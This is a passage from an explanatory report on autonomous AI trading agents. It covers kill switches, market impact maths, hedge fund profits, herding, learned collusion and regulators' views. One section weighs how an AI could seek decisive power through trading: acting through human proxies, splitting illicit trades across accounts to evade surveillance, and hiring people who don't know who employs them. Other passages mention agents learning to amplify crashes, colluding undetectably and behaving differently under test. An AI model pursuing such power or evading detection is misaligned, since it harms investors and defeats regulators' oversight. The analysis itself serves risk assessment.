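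Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", but she raised the market-wide switch as a question for research and did not propose a rule. A Reuters report took the speech, perhaps rightly, as a sign of new rules, after years in which the Bank had insisted that the existing ones were enough.

The CFTC is at an earlier stage. It planned a public forum for 28 October 2026 with a panel on whether and how its rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Michael Selig, the agency's chairman, promised a "grounded" approach that takes account of the risks and asked the industry for its views, Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports.

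Any such rules would have to specify how to identify an agent and who is liable for its trades. CME's order label already separates manual from automated orders, and an exchange could add a third value for AI agents, or a code for the model they use. But an agent that clicks buttons on a broker's website could look like a person.

In the Knight and Citigroup cases, regulators fined the firm that had sent the orders. Liability is harder to assign when a customer connects one company's model to a brokerage account at another company. Robinhood's terms hold the customer responsible, even though the customer may have no idea how the model works. The EU makes professional firms responsible for the algorithms they use, whoever wrote them, which at least gives someone with money and expertise a reason to test them.

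### Objections to a market-wide switch

Stopping many programs at once could cause the damage that a kill switch is meant to prevent. Market makers' programs supply many of the prices at which others trade, and at the four Dutch firms in the AFM's study, most of those programs used machine learning. If a regulator switched off all AI trading while prices were falling, anyone who still needed to sell might find hardly any buyers. During the Flash Crash of 2010, prices kept falling as high-frequency firms withdrew from the market. The CFTC's withdrawal document lists the sudden loss of a market maker's orders among the disruptions that exchanges should guard against.

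A kill switch also cancels orders but leaves positions in place. Suppose a program buys $10 million of index futures and is about to sell $10 million of the shares in the index, to profit from a small gap between the two prices. If the switch stops it between the two trades, the firm is left with a $10 million bet that shares will rise. Letting a stopped program place orders that only shrink its position would reduce this problem, but the program would need to be working well enough to track its holdings accurately.

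Traders may also rush to sell before a halt they expect. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after falling prices had closed the market early on two days. A halt aimed at AI would be harder to predict than one triggered by a price fall of a published percentage. This might prevent the rush but would make the authorities' decision more contentious.

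The authorities would also have to work out within minutes that faulty AI was the cause. A breaker triggered by prices doesn't require that diagnosis, and it stops a panic among people just as well. This is a strong argument for improving the existing breakers before building one for AI, unless the simulations show a danger that price limits would miss.

Activity spread over many accounts is even harder to stop. Suppose 1,000 customers of 20 brokers use agents built on the same language model, and each agent sells $50,000 of one small company's shares on the same afternoon. The sales total $50 million, but every account is within its limits, and each broker sees only about $2.5 million of the selling. A single operator could do the same deliberately by opening accounts in many names. Each broker's kill switch can stop only that broker's customers, and an exchange may receive the orders through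 20 firms with nothing to connect them.

The company that supplies the model could cut off all 1,000 agents at once, but that would also stop every other agent that uses the model, including those doing nothing wrong. It couldn't stop agents whose owners run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. And an agent that trades from its own cryptocurrency wallet may have no broker.

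## How much one AI system could gain by trading

An AI system that traded as well as the most successful firms could make tens of billions of dollars a year. That would buy less than 0.1% of the world's listed shares. Getting much richer would be hard, because big orders move prices against the trader and other firms would use AI to seek the same profits.

### Volume, assets, profit and influence

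A program's share of trading volume is a poor guide to how much money it controls, how much profit it keeps or how far it can move prices. An execution algorithm that handled a tenth of all share trading would own none of the shares, keep none of the profit and move prices as little as possible.

Even a firm that trades huge volumes with its own money can earn little per dollar traded. XTX Markets claims to trade $250 billion a day, or about $63 trillion in a year of 250 trading days. Its reported annual profit of £1.28 billion is roughly a quarter of a cent for every $100 traded, assuming the two figures describe similar years. Like other market makers, it also holds few assets relative to its trading volume, whereas index funds have large holdings and trade little.

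An AI seeking profit could earn more by trading more only until market impact, the price movement caused by its own trades, cancels the advantage of its forecasts. The amount it trades at that point is the strategy's capacity.

### The square-root law

For a large order that a trader splits into pieces, the usual estimate of market impact is

I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here, I is the average price change between the start and end of the order, Q is the size of the order, V is the asset's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility (the usual size of a day's price change) and Y is a constant near 1. If Y is 1, σ is 2% and V is $1 billion, buying $10 million of the asset raises its price by 0.2%. Buying four times as much, $40 million, only doubles the increase, to 0.4%.

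The best evidence comes from Japan. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the trading records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, whereas most earlier studies had relied on private records from particular hedge funds. Sato and Kanazawa fitted a curve for each heavily traded share in each of two periods, estimating the power of Q from the data. Across 2,299 curves, the power averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated a market in which the true power was exactly one half, they got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062, so most of the variation between shares looks like sampling error. The review *Market Impact* (2022) cites research that found the same pattern in Bitcoin trading.

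Researchers still disagree about how well the square-root law fits very large and very small orders. *Beyond the square root* (Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues, 2014) found that, for American share orders from 2007 to 2009, the square root fitted well only over about a hundredfold range of sizes, while a logarithm fitted over a range of nearly 100,000 to one. Logarithms flatten out sooner, so the square root may overstate the cost of the biggest trades. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found that the square root fitted better than a logarithm for Apple's shares, but it covers only that company over 178 trading days and relies on guesses about which anonymous trades belonged to the same order. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the market's volume, and less well outside that range.

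There is also no agreed explanation for the law, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025). A traditional theory is that buying raises prices because other traders suspect the buyer knows something. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) gives good evidence against this. It randomly shuffled the identities of Tokyo traders to create artificial "large orders" out of unrelated trades, and these had the same impact as real ones. If impact is mechanical in this way, an AI couldn't avoid it by hiding how much it knows.

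### The best size for one trade

Suppose an AI correctly expects a share to rise by 0.5% for reasons the market has missed. This 0.5% is its edge, e. As before, Y is 1, volatility is 2% and daily volume is $1 billion.

The AI doesn't pay the full impact on every share, because its first purchases happen before the price has moved much. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) notes that impact also follows a square root while the order is in progress. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so the average cost is two thirds of the peak impact. The expected profit is therefore

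eQ − (2/3)YσQ√(Q/V)

It is highest when Q = V(e/Yσ)². At that size, market impact takes two thirds of the edge and the AI keeps eQ/3.

| Amount bought | Peak impact | Average cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.6 million | 0.25% | 0.17% | $52,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50% | 0.33% | $104,000 |
| $140.6 million | 0.75% | 0.50% | $0 |
| $250 million | 1.00% | 0.67% | −$417,000 |

The most profitable trade is $62.5 million. By the end of it, the AI has pushed the price up by 0.5%, the full rise it forecast, so buying more would lose money. The first 25% of the money earns half of the profit.

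Better forecasts raise profit far more than extra money does. If the edge doubles to 1%, the best trade quadruples to $250 million and the expected profit rises eightfold, to $833,000. That trade would be 25% of daily volume, well outside the range in which the law is reliable, so the profit is only a rough estimate. The best neural network in the academic study of American shares described earlier made monthly forecasts whose correlation with actual returns was about 0.06. A daily forecast of the same quality would have a typical edge of 0.06 × 2%, or 0.12%, so the best trade would be $3.6 million and the expected profit about $1,400. The expected profit from the original 0.5% edge, which is roughly four times as large, is 72 times as much.

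Greater intelligence can't increase an AI's trading gains indefinitely. If a share is 0.5% too cheap, even a perfect forecaster with no advance knowledge of the news can expect to gain only 0.5% by buying it. Once the AI finds most of the errors in current prices, further intelligence adds little.

The dollar amounts also depend heavily on Y, because profit is proportional to 1/Y². Sato and Kanazawa's average Y was 0.84 when they grouped orders by stock and 1.50 when they grouped them by trader, which would give profits of $147,000 and $46,000 respectively. For Apple, the estimate of Y was 0.69 before a correction for bias and 0.34 after. The example also leaves out the cost of selling. If the AI has to sell the shares at the same average cost, after the impact of its buying has faded, the most profitable trade size falls to $15.6 million and the profit to $26,000.

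### What the most profitable traders make

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is the best-known case of a strategy that reached its capacity. Jim Simons, the firm's founder, believed its algorithms would stop working if the fund got too large. According to Fortune (2024), he closed it to new money in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005 and returned the profits every year to keep it at around $10 billion. It gained 76% in 2020, while the firm's funds for outside investors had double-digit losses. In 2009, with $9 billion, it made 41% after fees. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010) reports that the firm's main outside fund lost money that year for the third year running.

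The public funds follow different strategies, so they don't show exactly what would happen to Medallion with more money. But Renaissance's owners would have earned more by letting their own fund grow if it could have kept its returns, and they chose to take the money out. Medallion made about $55 billion in total profit over its first 28 years, according to BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box*.

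Very large hedge funds tend to have lower returns. Millennium, with $83.5 billion, made 10.5% in 2025, and Citadel's flagship fund made 10.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. Returns can also be modest for reasons other than size. Bridgewater's machine-learning fund, with a little over $5 billion, made 11%, while the firm's larger Pure Alpha fund made 34%.

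Some trading firms now make far more than Medallion ever did in a year.

| Trader | Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $39.6 billion | Net trading revenue |
| Jane Street | January–July 2026 | Over $40 billion | Net trading revenue |
| Hudson River Trading | April–June 2026 | $11.4 billion | Trading revenue |
| Quadrature Capital | Latest reported year | $8.7 billion | Trading profits |
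| Medallion | 2020 | About $7.6 billion | 76% of $10 billion |

The Jane Street figures come from VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Jane Street Lost $15 Billion in Its First Down Month*. The Hudson River figure comes from Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), a one-line report on a Chinese financial site. The Quadrature figure comes from Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*. Citadel Securities, the market maker, had net trading revenue of about $9.7 billion in 2024.

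In the first quarter of 2026, Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion on revenue of $16.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Its revenue overstates what the firm makes by trading quickly and often, because that revenue includes gains on long-term investments such as its stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so all of Jane Street's 2025 revenue would have bought less than 0.04% of them. Its revenue is much closer to that of the biggest AI developers, which also take in tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer whose system earned as much as Jane Street might roughly double its revenue, which would be a big change for the company but not for the world economy.

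These firms' earnings can still grow. Jane Street made more in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, despite losing about $15 billion in July. A better trader might raise the total further. There is stronger evidence for a limit on what one strategy can earn, as with Medallion, than for a limit on what one organisation can earn from thousands of strategies.

### From doubling to a steady income

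The table below repeats the earlier example of an AI that doubles $10,000 every month, but with two alternative limits on how much it can make in a month. The lower limit, $500 million, comes to $6 billion a year, somewhat less than Medallion's gain in 2020. The higher, $3.3 billion, is Jane Street's average monthly revenue in 2025.

| After | No limit | At most $500 million a month | At most $3.3 billion a month |
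|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $41 million | $41 million | $41 million |
| 18 months | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 24 months | $168 billion | $4.7 billion | $22 billion |
| 36 months | $687 trillion | $10.7 billion | $61 billion |

The limits make no difference in the first year, so an AI could double a small account every month that year. Projecting that growth over two more years would overestimate the account's size by a factor of more than 10,000. In the third year, an AI with the lower limit still makes $6 billion, but its money grows by 5–11% a month instead of 100%, and the rate keeps falling.

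A less extreme example is based on Medallion's history. If a $10 billion fund earned 41% a year and reinvested all its profits at that rate, it would have about $311 billion after ten years and $9.6 trillion after 20. If the owners instead withdrew the profits each year, they would have collected $82 billion after 20 years and would still have the original $10 billion in the fund.

### More markets and longer forecasts

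A superior AI system could trade in many markets at once. If it found a 0.5% edge every trading day in 1,000 separate markets like the one in the example, it would make about $26 billion a year. With a 0.12% edge, it would make about $360 million. Trading in many markets can therefore bring in a very large income, but only if the AI is much better than the best published models in nearly all of them.

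The $26 billion estimate is generous. Only the most heavily traded assets have a daily volume of $1 billion, and in this formula a market with a tenth of the volume gives a tenth of the profit. The calculation also includes the cost of buying but not of selling. Many of the 1,000 forecasts would have the same cause, such as an expected cut in interest rates, so the AI would be making one large bet through many assets, and its buying in one market would soon move prices in the others.

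Longer forecasts can support much larger trades, because prices can be wrong by more over a year than over a day. With an edge of 5%, the formula gives a best trade of $6.25 billion in the same stock and an expected profit of $104 million, 1,000 times the profit with an edge of 0.5%. Buying that much stock while staying within 10% of daily volume would take about 63 trading days. Spreading an order over T days doesn't reduce its impact under the square-root law, because volatility over T days is σ√T and volume is VT, so T cancels out.

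The share's price would typically move by about 32% in either direction over that year, so the AI could easily lose money even if its forecast was sound. It would need many such bets and years of results to show that its forecasts were good, and a competitor might notice the same mispricing in that time.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund he started after publishing an essay on AI in 2024 that attracted a following in Silicon Valley. The fund invested heavily in companies that stood to gain from AI and grew to $45 billion within about two years, though some of the growth came from investors' deposits. This is evidence for the wealth view, because a person with an unusual long-term view of one industry came to control tens of billions of dollars.

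### Lenders and rivals

The same fund's collapse shows the danger of using borrowed money to grow faster. In July 2026, shares in AI companies fell, and the fund's lenders demanded more money. The fund lost 67% that month and had to sell most of its public shares, many of them to Citadel at a discount, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Its leverage had reportedly reached 400%. If a fund holds assets worth four times its own money, it loses about two thirds of that money when their price falls 17%.

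An AI would face the same problem even if its forecasts were right in the end. Lenders set their terms by what they could recover from a forced sale, and the more of a company's shares a fund owns, the lower the price it would get by selling them quickly. An AI could avoid this by not borrowing, but then its capital would grow more slowly.

Rival systems can remove the profit much sooner. *Co-impact* found that when several investors trade at the same time, the square-root law applies to their combined order. Suppose two AI systems have the same 0.5% edge and each buys $62.5 million, the most profitable amount for a system trading alone. Together they push the price up by 0.71%, and each one's profit falls from $104,000 to $18,000. If a third system does the same, each loses $48,000.

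The systems could learn to trade less, but they would still have to share the profit from any one mispricing. The history of AI-driven hedge funds fits this pattern, since the advantage that Chen and colleagues found for the years before 2017 later disappeared. An AI would have to compete with firms such as XTX and Hudson River, which already use machine learning and can buy or build better models as they become available. A system years ahead of all others would avoid this competition for a while. One only a few months ahead might have time to make billions, but not to keep multiplying them.

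### Secret information, crime and legal ownership

An AI might know things that other traders don't. It could combine public records that nobody else has time to read, which is legal and which many funds already try to do. This advantage will shrink as more firms use similar systems to read the same records. Confidential information can give a much larger advantage. If an AI learned that a company was about to receive a takeover offer 20% above the market price, its profit would be limited by how many shares it could find and how much it could buy before someone noticed. The square-root formula can't be used to size this trade, because it gives a best trade of $100 billion, or 100 days of volume, and it doesn't hold for orders anywhere near that size.

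Trading on such information is usually illegal, and the profit can help reveal it. Exchanges and regulators can look up who bought shares shortly before an announcement, and a purchase large enough to matter to an AI seeking great wealth would be easy to find. Smaller crimes are harder to catch, especially if an AI spreads its trades over many accounts, as in the example of 1,000 customers at 20 brokers. Surveillance is therefore more likely to stop an AI from making $100 billion this way than from making $10 million, though no one knows how much illegal trading goes undetected.

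An AI also needs someone to own the account. No major legal system lets a computer program own shares, and a broker's customer must be a person or an organisation. The AI could persuade someone to act for it, or direct a company whose owner follows its advice without question. That person could still refuse or take the money, and the authorities could question them and freeze the account. Regulators can also seek information from a trader's business partners. After Situational Awareness's losses, the SEC asked the banks that had lent to the fund for information about it, according to News Anyway. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a legal owner, but it gives an AI access to much smaller markets.

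### What decisive power would require

An AI would need $1 trillion to own 1% of a $100 trillion stock market. Jane Street would take 25 years to bring in that much at its 2025 revenue, even if it had no expenses. The AI would then have only 1% of the votes at the average company. It could buy control of some important companies for much less, but most countries require large purchases of one company's shares to be disclosed, and governments can block a takeover.

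The AI's extra profits would also have to come from other investors. To make $1 trillion a year more by trading in that market than by holding shares, it would have to take an average of 1% of all other investors' holdings each year. They could respond by trading less or moving to index funds, which would leave the AI with fewer people to trade with. Governments would probably step in too if one trader were visibly taking that much money from pensions and savings.

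Controlling prices without owning much would be no easier. In the example market, raising a share's price by 1% takes $250 million of buying. Zarinelli and colleagues found that after an order ended, its effect on the price fell on average to about two thirds of its peak. To keep a share overpriced, an AI would have to keep buying from everyone who noticed the price was too high.

To gain decisive power by trading, an AI would need an advantage that competitors couldn't copy for years and mispricings big enough to absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. Lenders, brokers and governments would also have to let it keep growing after it attracted attention, and money would have to buy things the AI couldn't get by other means. An AI far beyond any current system might meet the first two conditions. But it could probably also earn money by inventing products or running companies, which doesn't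 require someone to take the losing side of a trade.

An AI could do a lot of harm with much less money. A few million dollars would rent computers and pay people who didn't know who was employing them. Market impact is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could buy control of the economy by trading, but it would hardly restrict a skilled trader at this smaller scale. The main obstacles would be finding a reliable edge and getting access to an account.

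## Whether learned traders act alike or collude

Many programs can move a market together even if none controls much money. In herding, programs with similar data or goals buy or sell at the same time. In collusion without communication, each program learns that it earns more when it and its rivals all trade cautiously. Crashes in real markets show that programs can worsen one another's selling. The evidence that learned traders collude comes almost entirely from simulations.

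### The Flash Crash and the dispute over its cause

In September 2010, staff at the SEC and the CFTC published the official account of the Flash Crash. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Such a rule sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade, but 2,700 if high-frequency firms triple that volume by trading with each other. The company finished in about 20 minutes, although a sale of the same size within the previous year had taken it more than five hours.

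High trading volume made it look as if more people wanted to buy than really did. In 14 seconds just before the trading pause, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The trouble then spread to individual shares, where many market makers' systems stopped quoting or offered much worse prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

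CME objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. The official figures partly support this defence, since the fund sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts while the price was falling and the rest during the recovery. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, who had records of individual accounts, concluded that high-frequency firms didn't trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara blamed orders that had been unusually one-sided for hours. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that the measure behind this claim peaked only after the crash.

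American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing the same futures market that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash.

Researchers still disagree about how much each of these things contributed, but none of the explanations needs a learned model.

### How similar models could sell together

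Suppose 100 funds each typically buy or sell $10 million of a share in a day. If their decisions are unrelated, most of the trades cancel out. The typical size of the combined order is

s√(N + N(N − 1)r)

where s is the typical size of one fund's order, N is the number of funds and r is the correlation between any two of them. The last column below applies the square-root law of market impact to a share with a daily volume of $1 billion and a volatility of 2%.

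| Correlation between funds | Typical combined order | Price movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | $330 million | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | $711 million | 1.7% |
| 1 | $1 billion | 2.0% |

A correlation of 0.1 more than triples the combined order, though anyone comparing two of the funds would hardly notice it. (All but the first order are larger than the sizes for which the law is reliable, so those price movements are rough.)

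Models can trade alike because they learn from the same data, have the same goal or come from the same supplier. The software around a model can also make trades more alike. In Barton and colleagues' futures accounts, nearly half of new positions were in the nine assets that happened to be listed in the prompt. Using different models may not reduce the similarity much. The agents in Wang's backtest of 2020 ran on six models from several companies, yet on average they sold most of their shares during the crash.

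The best evidence of herding by systematic funds in a real market comes from August 2007, when many funds that traded shares by statistical rules lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo reconstructed the losses with a simple strategy that bought the previous day's losers and bet against its winners. The strategy lost 6.85% over three days, then gained 5.92% on the fourth. They inferred that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which hurt every fund with similar positions and made some of them sell too. They had no records of the funds' trades to confirm this, but the quick recovery fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

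### How two learners can collude without a message

Regulators have an additional worry about programs that learn from their own trades. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), economists at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, study trading algorithms that use reinforcement learning. Each trader i in their model chooses its order x to solve

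Vᵢ(s) = max over x of {E[uᵢ | s, x] + ρE[Vᵢ(s′) | s, x]}

Here s is the current state, s′ the next one, uᵢ the trader's profit and ρ the weight on future profits. The profit also depends on what the other traders do, so the market each trader faces changes as the others learn.

Their paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, builds on a standard model of informed trading. A few informed traders know what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and other investors respond only to the price. The price is set by a market maker, who sees the total of the informed and noise orders but not who sent them.

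The informed traders start with no strategy. They use Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each order seems in each state. The state consists of the last price and the asset's current value. After every round, the learner updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next state]

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes an entry. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, and both the old entry and the best next entry are 20,000. A profit of $1,125 makes the term in brackets 20,125, so the new entry is 20,012.5. The learner usually picks the order with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

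A simplified example shows why traders can earn more by buying less. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $3 more than its price, and suppose every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

| Orders | Price rise | Trader A's profit | Trader B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buys 1,000 | $2.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each buys 750 | $1.50 | $1,125 | $1,125 |
| A buys 1,125, B buys 750 | $1.88 | $1,266 | $844 |

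If each trader buys 1,000 shares, neither can do better by changing its order alone, so this is the competitive result. In a cartel, each would buy 750, but either one could earn $141 more in one round by buying 1,125 instead.

The paper finds two ways for the learners to still stay near the cartel's result. In one, which it calls "artificial intelligence", they learn to punish cheating without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. B can't see A's order, but it can see that the price rose by $1.88 instead of $1.50, so it buys more in the next rounds. Each round of competition costs A $125. With ρ at 0.95, one round of punishment costs A $119 in present value, which is less than it gained by cheating. Two rounds cost $232, which makes cheating unprofitable.

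Traders can punish cheating only if they can recognise it from the price. If noise traders often move the price by a dollar, B can't tell whether A bought too much. So the paper finds this kind of collusion only where noise trading is limited and prices don't already reflect information closely.

The other route, "artificial stupidity", works even in noisy markets. Random price changes affect the profit on a large order more than on a small one. If a large order does badly by chance, the learner gives it a low value and may never try it again, which leaves the error uncorrected. If the order does well by chance, the learner repeats it until later results correct the estimate. Learners therefore drift towards small orders. Because they share this bias, they all trade too cautiously and earn more than they would in competition.

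The economists measure collusion by where profits fall between the competitive and cartel levels:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, an average profit of $1,090 gives a Δ of 0.72. Learners that punish and learners that are merely too cautious can have the same Δ, so high profits alone aren't enough to tell which behavior produced them.

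Such collusion harms people outside the group because the informed traders trade less, so prices reflect less of what they know. In the example, the price closes half the $3 gap when the traders collude and two thirds when they compete.

### Could this happen outside a simulation?

Simple Q-learners need at least millions of rounds of training in a market whose rules never change. At one round a second, an American trading day has 23,400 rounds, so a million would take about two months of trading and 100 million about 17 years. At a thousand rounds a second, 100 million would take less than a week, but much of what happens in a thousandth of a second is noise. Learners based on neural networks could need fewer rounds because they can generalise from similar states, though they may learn different strategies.

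Firms can speed up training with a simulator, but a model trained on past orders can't learn that cheating brings punishment. It could still learn to be too cautious after a few unlucky results, which makes the "stupid" route harder to dismiss.

Real markets also have more competitors. If the two traders in the example keep buying 750 shares each and a third firm also buys 750, each colluding trader's profit halves to $563. The third firm earns the same amount without having learned to collude. Collusion therefore seems more likely in assets that few firms can trade profitably than in the shares of the largest companies. It also requires learned models that choose orders, and none of the four Dutch trading firms in the AFM's 2022 study used reinforcement learning for that.

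Human traders have done something similar. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many popular Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. Investigators found recordings of traders pressuring colleagues who broke the convention, and the dealers' firms later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

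Two learning programs would produce no such recordings. In a presentation to the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) said that authorities detect human collusion through explicit communication or shared intent, and that AI may reach the same outcome differently. He added that the research relies on simulated traders because systems with several learners are hard to analyse mathematically and researchers lack the data to study them in real markets.

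Outside finance, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred from price patterns which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that algorithms can weaken competition between real businesses, but the rivalry between two petrol stations on one road is far more stable than that between trading firms on a stock exchange. No public study is known to have found learned models colluding in a financial market.

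### Runs and herds in simulated markets

A 2026 simulation by the European Central Bank compared Q-learning agents with agents built on language models. The Q-learning agents coordinated strongly and could produce dynamics like those of a bank run, while the behavior of the language-model agents varied more.

Learners could end up in a run on a fund. Suppose ten investors each have $10 in one. Anyone may leave with the full $10 while money lasts, but the fund gets only 80 cents on the dollar for assets it sells in a hurry. If everyone stays, the assets grow by 5% and each investor's share is worth $10.50. If five leave, the fund has to sell $62.50 of assets to pay them $50. The remaining $37.50 grows by 5%, which leaves the other five investors with about $7.90 each.

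A learner does best by staying if everyone else stays, but by leaving if many others leave. Early in training, learners choose almost at random, so about half leave in a typical round. Each one learns that leaving pays better, and soon they all leave and get only $8 each. The result depends on the learners' early experience as well as on the fund, so a different training method could lead the same learners to stay.

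Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested language models for a different kind of herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. They gave the models an experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. In the experiment, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did.

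Suppose an asset is worth either $0 or $100, with equal probability, and each hint is right 70% of the time. After one purchase based on a good hint, the asset's expected value is $70, and after two it is $84. If the price has risen to $84, a trader with a bad hint should value the asset at $70 and sell rather than copy the earlier buyers. But if the price is only $60, because the market maker doesn't know whether the earlier buyers had any information, the trader should buy despite the bad hint. Copying others can therefore be rational.

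Hansen and Lee found that the language models relied on their private information more than people did and were less likely to copy the crowd by mistake. They therefore suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, the models could be induced to herd when they were instructed to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice.

The models in that experiment received different private hints. Real funds often buy the same data and read the same news, so many copies of a model could reach the same conclusion even if each reasoned carefully from its own information. The experiment is good evidence against blind imitation but much weaker evidence against herding caused by shared inputs.

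### What Breeden and Hall expect

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden warned that agents could react alike in a crisis and argued that AI makes stress tests with several rounds more important. In these exercises, which the Bank of England already runs, banks and funds say what they would do, learn how others responded and then answer again. The first round might show 50 funds each planning a reasonable sale, and only the next would show how they react to the price fall caused by their combined sales.

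In a letter published in April, the Bank rejected the view of Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to the trade magazine Insurance Journal.

Jonathan Hall went further than Breeden, arguing that agents might learn to profit from instability. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, examined how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He was concerned with what he called deep trading agents, which operate semi-autonomously and which their users only partly understand. Milliken (2024), in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, reported that Hall told his audience that "neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock".

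For example, suppose prices have already fallen 3%, and another 1% fall would make lenders force several funds to sell. An agent could bet on a fall, sell enough to cause that last 1%, and then buy back cheaply from the funds. If this earned money in training, the agent could learn to do it without anyone telling it to cause a crash.

Hall accepted that such agents would make markets more efficient in good times, but he feared an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. He wanted firms to train and test agents in simulated markets alongside other agents. This would test for collusion better than replaying past prices, though it might also let the agents learn to collude. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he also warned that agents could collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads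 of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In a speech on 11 November 2026 called *Principals and Agents*, he argued that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's (2026) summary in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee's stability assessment examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information or interact with one another, Business Quarter reports.

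Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised similar concerns in a speech on 16 November, listing herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning algorithms among the risks of AI, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. The article also reports that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk. The reasons it gives are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and a fall in their earnings, so the figure isn't evidence of widespread worry about trading agents.

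### Project Logos

Breeden's main hope for better evidence is Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announced it on 4 June as a joint project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. The researchers plan to compare the agents with asset managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to learn how the agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

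The comparison with fixed rules matters because any group of funds will sometimes sell together, with or without AI. If prices fall and every manager has a risk limit, they may all sell. Only selling beyond what fixed rules produce would be evidence that language models add to the danger. BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to study amplification under stress and ways to influence the agents' behaviour, according to a poster for the project.

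BIS is not known to have published any results. Even good results would apply to real markets only if the simulated agents resemble those that firms use, which have their own prompts, data and risk limits. Breeden also mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. An agent that holds its positions in a simulated crash might therefore sell in a real one.

### Why learned traders might steady prices

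Trading firms have a strong incentive to differ from one another, because market impact shrinks the profits of firms that trade on the same forecast. A fund whose model duplicates its rivals' therefore has reason to look for other data or a longer horizon. If some models buy a share because it has become cheap while others sell it because it is falling, the buyers limit the fall. The more varied behaviour of language models in the European Central Bank's simulation is also some evidence that learned traders need not act alike.

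In a crisis, the incentive for funds to trade differently from one another can weaken. A fund that needs cash to repay a lender has to sell even if its model forecasts a recovery, and a risk limit can force the same sale. Funds whose models have long produced different forecasts could then briefly trade alike, so low correlation in calm markets is only modest reassurance.

Evidence from real funds is thin. The 2026 version of Chen, Sialm and Xu's hedge fund study supports the view that learned models add variety, but an earlier draft found the opposite. Monthly returns also can't show whether the funds' models would all place sell orders within the same ten minutes.
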